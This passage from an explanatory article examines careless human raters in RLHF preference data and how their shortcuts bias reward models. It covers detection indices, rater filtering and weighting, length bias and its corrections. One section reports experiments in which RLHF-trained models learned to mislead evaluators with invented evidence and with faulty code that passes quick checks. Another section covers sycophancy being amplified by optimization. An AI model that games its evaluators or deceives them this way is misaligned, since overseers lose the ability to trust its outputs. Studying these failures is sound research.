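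Donche, Chauliac and colleagues (2025), in *Careless responding in online student learning surveys*, found a similar pattern among 1,111 first-year university students in Belgium, Greece and Italy. The indices overlapped little, except that Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.70 with the variability of a student's answers. A statistical model sorted the students into a careful group (75.2%), a group with more random-looking answers (18.4%) and a group with more straightlining (6.4%).

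The model used no independent evidence of who had paid attention, so the random-looking group may include students with strong and varied opinions. Even-odd consistency was particularly unreliable because only four scales had enough questions, so each student's correlation was calculated from just four points. The careless groups also had higher internal consistency than the careful group on about half the scales, probably because straightlining makes answers agree. High consistency therefore doesn't prove that a rater paid attention.

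Estimates of how many respondents are careless vary widely. Curran puts the average at around 10%. Bowling and colleagues suggest that 5% to 15% of survey responses show notable carelessness, and that many more people are careless for part of a survey. Donche and colleagues cite a range of 1% to 30% from Curran and a figure of up to 50% from Ward and Meade, and note that the estimate depends on how researchers use the carelessness indices. These estimates all come from questionnaires, so a client can only guess whether 10% of raters will be careless.

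The current advice is to combine methods. Curran recommends applying several in series, each to remove the kind of carelessness it detects best, and documenting the process so that others can repeat it. Bowling and colleagues also recommend combining different kinds of index. Ward and Meade offer recommendations for different levels of screening and cover prevention, removal and reporting. But each extra index also flags some careful respondents. If four independent indices each wrongly flag 5% of careful respondents, removing everyone flagged by any of them would remove about 19% of careful respondents.

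### Why the formulas don't transfer

Mahalanobis distance requires all raters to answer the same questions, but they usually judge different pairs of responses. Even-odd consistency requires several answers on each trait, but a preference task may produce just one choice per pair, with the pairs covering unrelated subjects. Two pairs are also rarely near-synonyms the way two survey questions can be.

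Long runs of the same choice are also ambiguous, because a careful rater may choose model A twenty times in a row if it is better than model B. The indices detect inconsistency or repetition, so they can miss a rater who always chooses the longer response. That rater's choices are consistent and, if the software shuffles the sides, include both left and right.

### Indices for preference data

Longstring works if the software randomly assigns responses to the left and right of the screen and the client counts runs of the same side instead of the same model. A careful rater should choose the left-hand response about half the time, however much better one model is. Over 100 pairs, 95% of careful raters would choose it between roughly 40% and 60% of the time.

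Long runs of choices for the same side can also reveal a rater who reads the outputs in the morning but just clicks left by late afternoon. The cutoff for run length has to rise with the number of pairs. Ten identical answers in a row were unusual among Donche's students, but a rater with no preference for either side has about a 9% chance of choosing the same side ten times in a row somewhere in 100 pairs, and a 38% chance in 500.

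In place of Mahalanobis distance, the client can use residuals, the differences between a rater's scores and the average scores other raters gave the same response. If the form has five attributes, each response produces a list of five residuals, e, and the distance becomes

D² = eᵀ S⁻¹ e

where S now describes how residuals vary together across all raters. Raters no longer need to see the same responses, but at least a few others must have scored each one. With three raters per response, the comparison relies on only two other people, so the client should average the distance over many responses. It is also best to subtract the rater's average residual first, because a strict rater who gives everything one point less may be reading perfectly well. For choices between two responses, the simplest equivalent is how often a rater agrees with the majority of the others.

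Repeated pairs replace even-odd and synonym checks. The client shows some pairs again with the sides swapped and calculates how often the rater chooses the same response. A rater who guesses will score about 50%, and one who always clicks left will score 0%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater.

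Twenty repeated pairs are too few to decide with confidence whether to remove a rater. In the small retest study described near the beginning, people preferred the same response both times in 68% of comparisons. With a pass mark of 13 out of 20, a rater whose true rate is 68% would fail 29% of the time, and a rater who guesses would pass 13% of the time. With 60 repeats and a pass mark of 36, both error rates fall to about 7% or 8%. Reading a 1,350-word pair costs about $1.40 under the earlier budget, so even 20 repeats cost $28 per rater and add 40% more work for someone who judges only 50 pairs. Repeating pairs with a clear winner is cheaper because careful raters should nearly always choose the same response again, so fewer repeats are needed.

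To catch reliance on length, the client can estimate a separate weight for each rater by extending the length-adjusted formula used earlier:

P(rater j chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αⱼq + βⱼd + γⱼs)))

In this formula, q is A's lead in quality according to other raters, d is the logarithm of the length ratio, and s is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The weights αⱼ, βⱼ and γⱼ measure how strongly rater j's choices depend on quality, length and screen position, respectively. For a guesser, all three should be close to zero.

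Weights estimated for a single rater are imprecise. If one response is typically about 65% longer than the other, 100 pairs give βⱼ a standard error of at least 0.4, which is too large to distinguish a weight of 0.6 from no reliance on length. For a rater who always picks the longer response, the best-fitting weight is infinite, and ordinary software may fail to produce an estimate. A hierarchical model reduces both problems by pulling each rater's weights toward the group average.

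As in the earlier formula, the quality term can absorb some of the other raters' preference for length, which would make βⱼ too low. The client therefore needs some pairs in which experts have established that the shorter response is better.

### Five raters and four checks

In the invented example below, five raters each judge 100 pairs plus a set of repeats with the sides swapped. In 60 of the 100 pairs, most of the other raters prefer the longer response. The client flags anyone who chooses the left-hand response less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, makes the same choice on less than 65% of the repeats, agrees with the others on less than 60% of pairs, or chooses the longer response more than 75% of the time.

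| Rater | Chose left | Same choice on repeats | Agreed with the others | Chose longer | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, careful | 52% | 85% | 80% | 56% | Nothing |
| Hugo, guesses | 47% | 50% | 52% | 48% | Repeats, agreement |
| Iris, always picks the longer response | 51% | 100% | 60% | 100% | Length |
| Jonas, always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | Side, repeats, agreement |
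| Kemi, careful, with minority views | 49% | 90% | 55% | 45% | Agreement |

A client who screened only by agreement would remove Kemi and keep Iris. Kemi reads everything but cares more than most people about whether a response admits uncertainty. Iris reads nothing and always picks the longer response, which the other raters also prefer 60% of the time. Iris also looks like the best rater on the project when judged by repeated items, because choosing by length gives the same answer each time.

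Together, the checks suggest what to do about each rater. Jonas's choices don't depend on the responses. Hugo could be guessing or could lack the expertise to judge, so the client should try him on easier pairs. Kemi is consistent and favors neither side nor the longer response, so carelessness is unlikely to explain her low agreement. Iris might sincerely prefer more detail, which the client can test by including a few pairs in which the longer response answers a different question.

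### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues tested what happens when a client keeps only the more consistent raters. They used PRISM, in which people scored conversations with AI models, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Both use scales of about 100 points.

First, they compared scores that the same person gave to very similar items and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is doubtful because a robustness check in the appendix, with the same similarity threshold, gives 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs.

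The filtering experiment used a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the rater's scores were grouped at random

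A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, while a ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Dividing by the rater's own variance avoids penalizing raters just for using more of the scale.

Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those with above-median ratios. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this gap as the shift that filtering causes. If the two halves contribute equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by 6.6 points, half the gap.

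The same analysis produced the figure mentioned earlier, that filtering changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful." According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 17 changes are 11% of the total. Both counts together are 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% figure comes from. If so, removing inconsistent raters has a smaller effect than it appears to.

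Some verdicts would change no matter which raters the researchers removed, because a small shift in a prompt's average score can change the verdict when that average is near 50. Comparing the results with those from randomly chosen halves of the raters would show how many changes were due to inconsistency.

### Careless or different?

The inconsistency ratio can't establish that the excluded raters were careless. Suppose two prompts are about explosives, one asking when gunpowder reached Europe and the other how to build a bomb. A rater who gives them harm scores of 5 and 95 has judged them more sensibly than one who gives both 90, but has far more variance within the theme. People who object to whole subjects will tend to have low ratios and high harm scores, while people who look at each request may have higher ratios and lower harm scores. That would produce the correlation of −0.65 that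 Ghafouri and colleagues found between the ratio and average harm, even if everyone read carefully.

Carelessness could also produce the difference in averages between more and less consistent raters. Bowling and colleagues report that inattentive respondents score closer to the middle of a scale on average than attentive ones. If attentive raters gave these prompts an average of 70, people who clicked at random would average 50 and look more permissive. Random clicking can have this effect whenever the attentive average is far from the midpoint, although Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the difference shows that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. A client can check whether the less consistent raters' scores are spread over the whole scale or concentrated near the bottom, since random clicking can't explain an average far below 50.

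Other results in the paper suggest that removing raters is an imprecise remedy. The ratio varied over four times as much between themes as between raters, so the topic seems to matter more than the person. The raters did not split into good and bad groups, which makes any cutoff arbitrary. Age, education, politics and other traits were weak predictors of the ratio. A filter may therefore leave the demographic mix intact but still remove many of the raters on one side of the argument about harm.

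Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but the earlier experiments on factual errors showed that a rater can pass an easy check and still read too little for the real task. In the 44 cases described earlier, the same person gave different scores to identical exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these cases to the absence of any real preference and only 4 to problems such as confusion or inattention. They based these categories mainly on the content and the scores, and had no record of what raters read. The very different scores for a greeting could equally come from someone dragging a slider without looking.

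A better test is to show the rater the disputed prompts again and ask for the reason behind each rating. A rater who again gives the gunpowder prompt a 5 and the bomb prompt a 95 is consistent about those prompts, regardless of the ratio for the theme.

*Controlling for careless responding requires causal justification* defines careless responding as reflecting something other than what the survey is meant to measure. The inconsistency ratio may not meet that condition, since a rater's opinion about harm can affect the ratio. Removing raters with high ratios would then partly filter raters by opinion. Surveys have the same problem. Donche and colleagues found that students' anxiety and procrastination scores correlated moderately with all four of their indices, so screening by those indices could change how anxious the remaining students appear. Ulitzsch and colleagues (2024) point out that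 researchers have studied the harm from careless data more than the harm from excluding valid data, and that exclusion can systematically remove particular subgroups.

### Exclusions in the webcam study

Chang and colleagues used both gaze thresholds and written summaries to screen workers for IFLLM, the dataset of mouse and gaze records described earlier. The thresholds flagged 39 of the 83 workers, but the researchers removed only 24, after finding their summaries weak or noncommittal. At least 15 flagged workers therefore stayed.

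The exclusions removed 29% of the workers but only 9.4% of the tasks, so the excluded workers had done, on average, about a quarter as many tasks as the others. Even the excluded workers had good records on the platform, because the project began with workers who held Mechanical Turk's "master" status and later admitted those with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% acceptance rate.

The human review was important because a low gaze score can come from a bad camera, and webcam tracking is much less accurate for people who wear glasses. An automatic rule might have removed careful workers because they wore glasses. Summaries are also an imperfect check, since a worker who reads well may write poorly. Chang and colleagues chose the thresholds empirically, which is reasonable for a first dataset, but the same thresholds might not work for a team with different cameras.

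### Removing, down-weighting or reporting both

Removing a rater is simple, and it is the right choice when the rater's answers clearly don't depend on the responses. Jonas's votes, for example, would contribute nothing at any weight. But screening can remove many careful people even when it seems accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are careless, and an index catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The client would remove 70 careless raters and 45 careful ones, so careful raters would make up 39% of those removed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook* adds that removing respondents shrinks the sample and makes it harder to generalize from. If a rater was careless for only one afternoon, the client can remove just that afternoon's ratings.

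Down-weighting keeps everyone but lets some ratings count for less. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's contribution to the reward model's training loss by a reliability score:

total loss = Σ (reliability of rater a × loss on rater a's labels)

The result depends on how the client measures reliability. Under a standard rule for combining independent votes, a rater who is right with probability p receives a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). If the client uses agreement with the others as p, Grace's weight is 1.39, Iris's is 0.41 and Kemi's is 0.20. Iris would count about twice as much as Kemi, even though Iris read none of the outputs. More elaborate models, such as Dawid and Skene's from 1979, estimate the correct labels and each rater's accuracy together. They can lead to the same mistake because they also treat persistent disagreement as error, unless the client adds trusted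 answers or models different points of view.

Down-weighting therefore suits raters who make more random mistakes than others, provided that the client measures reliability with clear repeats or known answers. It suits Iris less, because halving the weight of her votes only halves their bias toward length. Minority views like Kemi's need no penalty. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

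The client can also report the main result with and without the flagged raters. If model A beats model B by 56% to 44% with everyone and by 58% to 42% without the flagged raters, excluding them hardly changes the result. If the winner changes, readers need to know who the flagged raters were and why the client flagged them. This comparison doesn't settle which set of labels to train on, but a developer can train a small reward model on each set and compare the two models on pairs that experts have checked.

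### Fixing the rule in advance

A client who chooses the cutoff after seeing the results can pick one that gives the result they want. In PluriHarms, a strict limit on inconsistency makes the remaining raters look more worried about harm, and a lenient one makes them look less worried. A developer who wants a more permissive model would have a reason to prefer the lenient limit and could sincerely believe it was better. Four indices with five plausible cutoffs each give 625 possible rules, and a client could find one that favors almost any conclusion.

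The client should set the cutoffs on pilot data, write them down, and apply them to new raters. The rule should also state how many judgments a rater must complete before the client calculates any index, whether one flag is enough, and who reviews the flagged work. The reviewer shouldn't know which models the rater favored. Raters should have a chance to explain themselves before they lose work, particularly if their only flag is for disagreement.

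A later change to the rule can still be justified. For example, a software fault might have put every longer response on the left for a day, so that careful raters seemed to be just clicking on one side. The client should then correct the analysis, explain the change, and also publish the result under the original rule.

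## What satisficed labels do to a trained model

Some satisficed labels get past screening and are used in training. Their effect on the model depends on whether the raters' shortcuts cancel each other out or all favor the same kind of response.

### Careful raters, guessers and length-pickers

Suppose response A is better than response B, and careful raters choose A with probability p. A share c of raters are careful, a share g guess, and a share l always pick the longer response. Then

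P(a rater chooses A) = c × p + g × ½ + l × (1 if A is longer, 0 if A is shorter)

The Bradley-Terry model described at the beginning links this probability to the gap between two scores. Solving its formula for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

In the table below, careful raters choose the better response 70% of the time.

| Raters | Better response wins when longer | Better response wins when shorter | Score gap when longer | Score gap when shorter |
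|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 80% careful, 20% guessing | 66% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 60% careful, 20% guessing, 20% picking by length | 72% | 52% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 50% careful, 20% guessing, 30% picking by length | 75% | 45% | 1.10 | −0.20 |

Guessing shrinks the gap but never reverses it, so a client can compensate by collecting more labels. With 80% power, as before, showing that the better response wins more than half the time takes about 47 independent labels if every rater is careful and 75 if a fifth of them guess. In the third row, when the better response is shorter, it takes about 4,900.

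In the last row, the shorter response is better but loses, and adding more labels makes this wrong result more likely. With 11 raters, the majority would prefer the worse response 63% of the time. With 101 raters it would do so 84% of the time, and with 1,001 almost always.

The better but shorter response loses whenever

l > c × (2p − 1)

Guessers don't affect which response wins, because their votes split evenly on average. If the better response is shorter and careful raters choose it 70% of the time, it loses once there are more than 40 length-pickers for every 100 careful raters. If careful raters choose it only 55% of the time, because its advantage is hard to see, it loses once there are more than 10.

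Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, average the Bradley-Terry probability over the states a rater may be in, including mood and attention. They point out that a persistent shift in one direction survives averaging even when raters are independent. If raters' states are also correlated, each extra label adds less information. The paper presents a hypothesis without data and mainly concerns stress, but the same reasoning applies to raters who read carefully in the morning and choose by length in the afternoon.

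### From labels to scores to new responses

Suppose a reward model learns from many pairs, and the better response is the longer one in half of them. If 20% of raters pick by length, the best-fitting scores give a response 0.51 points for being better and 0.43 for being longer. If 30% do, it gets 0.45 for being better and 0.65 for being longer.

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it predicts human choices held out of training. With 30% of raters picking by length, a perfect judge of quality would match only 60% of the held-out choices, while a rule that always picked the longer response would match 65%, so a developer selecting for accuracy would choose the length rule.

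Optimization then enlarges the error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for an ideally trained language model:

share of a response after training ∝ share before training × e^(b × score)

Here b is the strength of optimization, which is higher when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose that before training, a model writes a shorter, better response and a longer, worse one equally often, and the worse one scores 0.20 higher, as in the last row of the first table. At b = 1, the trained model writes the worse response 55% of the time, which matches the share of raters who chose it. At b = 10, it does so 88% of the time.

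Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with users' mistaken beliefs instead of length, and their analysis assumes unlimited data. They conclude that optimization amplifies a bias in the scores but does not create it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, public reward models scored responses that agreed with the mistake higher, on average, than responses that corrected it. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

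### Models that learned to pass a quick check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on the trained model itself, though the models it used are now old. Wen's team trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could run their own tests.

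| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

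Correctness barely improved overall, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the reward model trained on Arena votes. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

The time limits make the experiment relevant to satisficing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. At 240 words a minute, a passage of that length takes about 16 minutes to read, so an evaluator could read about a fifth of it in three minutes. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and evaluators found this more convincing than the evidence it had invented before training.

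Wen and colleagues designed their programming reward to directly imitate a shortcut that evaluators took. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The trained model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator tried. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When the researchers rewarded the models for real correctness instead, correctness rose and the models misled evaluators much less.

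Evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). On the questions, a correct judgment also paid twice as much as a wrong one. The time limit and the difficulty of the task are therefore likelier explanations than low motivation, and some of the arguments might have fooled even a reader who had an hour.

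The experiment also didn't compare training on careful labels with training on careless ones. The programming reward used no human labels, and people with no time limit made the judgments behind the second row. The results are evidence of what a model can learn when its reward depends on an incomplete check, whatever made the check incomplete.

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the code. The software cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but no passage. Neither model had much chance of learning to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the main thing left to learn was how to sound convincing.

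Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, using the reward model based on Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they put the shortened passages back, accuracy was little better than chance, but raising the reward no longer lowered accuracy, so the newer model or the reasoning prompt must explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the other two rewards. They agree that optimizing for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

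Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. This limit makes the experiment a reasonable model of an extreme satisficer, who reads the argument and never opens the source. But the experiment is a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, since a competent developer would give the reward model the passage.

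*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a much larger share than before training, and vague or misleading language became more common. The comparison did not vary how carefully the evaluators read, so it can't establish that skimming caused these changes.

### How reward models come to favor length and style

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a model with rewards based on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. According to a summary by Wen and colleagues, the model learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

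*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward models rely on length by splitting test pairs by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter response. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B predicted 81% of choices when people had preferred the longer response and 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. For a reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%.

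These gaps don't prove that the raters satisficed. People chose the longer response in 58% of the test pairs, but careful raters with no interest in length could produce the same figure. If the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, and raters choose the better one 70% of the time, they will choose the longer one in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. Length will still help a reward model predict these choices, even if the model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

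Bharadwaj and colleagues have the best evidence that training itself adds bias. In the rewritten pairs described earlier, which exaggerated one feature at a time, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. Reward models preferred the padded response about 60% of the time, while people preferred it about a third of the time. But both preferred the structured version in about 90% of the pairs that tested lists, so in that case reward models may simply have learned a preference that people have.

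However, the people in that experiment had not labeled the training data, and they had more reason to read carefully than someone working through hundreds of pairs. So part of the difference between −0.12 and +0.36 could come from training the reward model on hurried raters' labels. To separate the two causes, a developer could collect careful and hurried labels for the same pairs, train a reward model on each set, and compare how much each model relies on length.

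### Treating length as a covariate

The simplest correction is the length term described earlier, which the developer adds to the reward model during training and drops when scoring new responses. In the invented mixture, even with 30% of raters picking by length, removing the 0.65 points for length leaves 0.45 in favor of the better response, so it wins even when it is shorter. But the correction requires enough pairs in which the better response is shorter, and the lawyers' comparisons had too few.

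Including response length in a reward model corrects the labels only if the length term is then dropped from the reward. Oprea and Bâra gave reward models response length and three other features in addition to the text, which raised the models' score for predicting human choices from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They kept length in the reward, so their method predicts the labels more accurately but doesn't correct them.

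Developers can also subtract a fixed penalty for every word. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on a small Llama model, with four training runs at each setting.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 80% | 84% |

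Training without the length penalty had not changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging adds words, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. A client who corrects for raters' reliance on length could therefore make the model rely more on raters' trust in a confident tone.

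### Debiased reward models

More elaborate methods change the reward model itself. ODIN trains it to produce separate scores for length and quality, then discards the length score. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to learn how the reward rises with length, then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer followed that curve. The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per word would be wrong for most long outputs. The table gives accuracy on the same test pairs as before.

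| Correction | Qwen, longer response chosen | Qwen, shorter response chosen | Gemma, longer response chosen | Gemma, shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The fitted curve balanced the two kinds of pair best, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. A Qwen model trained on the resulting choices wrote responses averaging 174 tokens instead of 254. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length, rose from 59% to 62%.

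Equal accuracy on both kinds of pair doesn't prove that the bias has gone, though. In the mixture with 20% length-pickers, a perfect judge of quality would match 60% of the labels favoring the longer response and 65% of those favoring the shorter one. It should disagree more often with labels favoring the longer response because more of them came from raters who picked by length.

Corrections can also go too far. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model rewarded wordy answers to school mathematics problems, while some of the best recent ones penalize them. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole benchmark. But when they compared responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training, four leading reward models favored shorter responses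 after the correction. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that stronger correction moved shorter responses up the ranking, but that alone doesn't show that those responses deserved to rank higher.

Another approach is to change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature, such as padding or jargon. This reduced reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's preference for lists. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead adds selected tied pairs. A tie between a long and a short response weakens the reward for length, but a careless tie does so even when the longer response was better.

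Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on corrections like these and found that none reported enough to show that its correction removed one bias without creating another. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of what the model writes.

### Weighting raters

A developer who knows which raters pick by length can give their labels less weight. In the mixture where 30% of raters pick by length, halving the weight of their labels raises the better but shorter response's share of the total weight from 45% to 53%, a majority.

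Down-weighting the wrong raters can make the labels worse. Repeated pairs expose guessers but not length-pickers. If the developer excludes all the guessers from the same mixture, the better response's share falls from 45% to 44%, because length-pickers now make up more of the group. If every rater reads carefully in the morning and picks by length in the afternoon, weights help only if the developer assigns them by session instead of by person.

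### When raters really want more detail

All of these corrections assume that the developer knows how much of the length effect to remove, but the labels may not contain that information. In the mixture with 20% length-pickers, the better response wins 72% of the time when it is longer and 52% when it is shorter. A second group of raters, who all read everything and value detail, could produce the same percentages if they valued quality at 0.51 points and extra detail at 0.43. Removing the length effect would improve a reward model trained on the mixture's labels, but with the second group's labels it would produce a model that leaves out explanations people want.

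More labels of the same kind would not help, since the two groups would still produce 72% and 52%. Lamparth and colleagues describe the general problem, in which many different reward functions fit the same preference data however large the sample. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favor detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

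Individual raters' records can help distinguish the groups. In the first, a fifth of raters choose the longer response every time, while in the second, everyone leans slightly toward it. If the records are ambiguous, the developer can repeat the length inversion, giving raters more time and better pay, before deciding how much to correct.

### Text that nobody read

Suppose a developer repairs the code at the end of the faulty leap-year response, changes nothing else, and asks raters to compare the repaired version with the original. As before, raters who don't notice the error guess. If 60% notice it, the developer needs about 20 labels to establish that the repaired version is better. If 10% notice it, the developer needs about 780, and if 2% notice it, about 19,600. If no one reads as far as the code, each version wins half the time, and the developer can't learn which one works from any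 number of labels.

The corrections can't solve this problem. A length penalty lowers the scores of the faulty and repaired versions of response A equally, and reweighting raters who all stopped before the code leaves the result at 50%. The penalty might make response B beat the faulty version, but B would then beat the repaired one by the same margin.

The reward model processes the whole response, so it could detect the bug if it had learned about similar bugs elsewhere. It could learn about them from labels on short responses where raters reached the code, or from labels by people who ran the code. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from having raters check the ends of a few hundred long responses than from buying thousands more labels from people who stop halfway.
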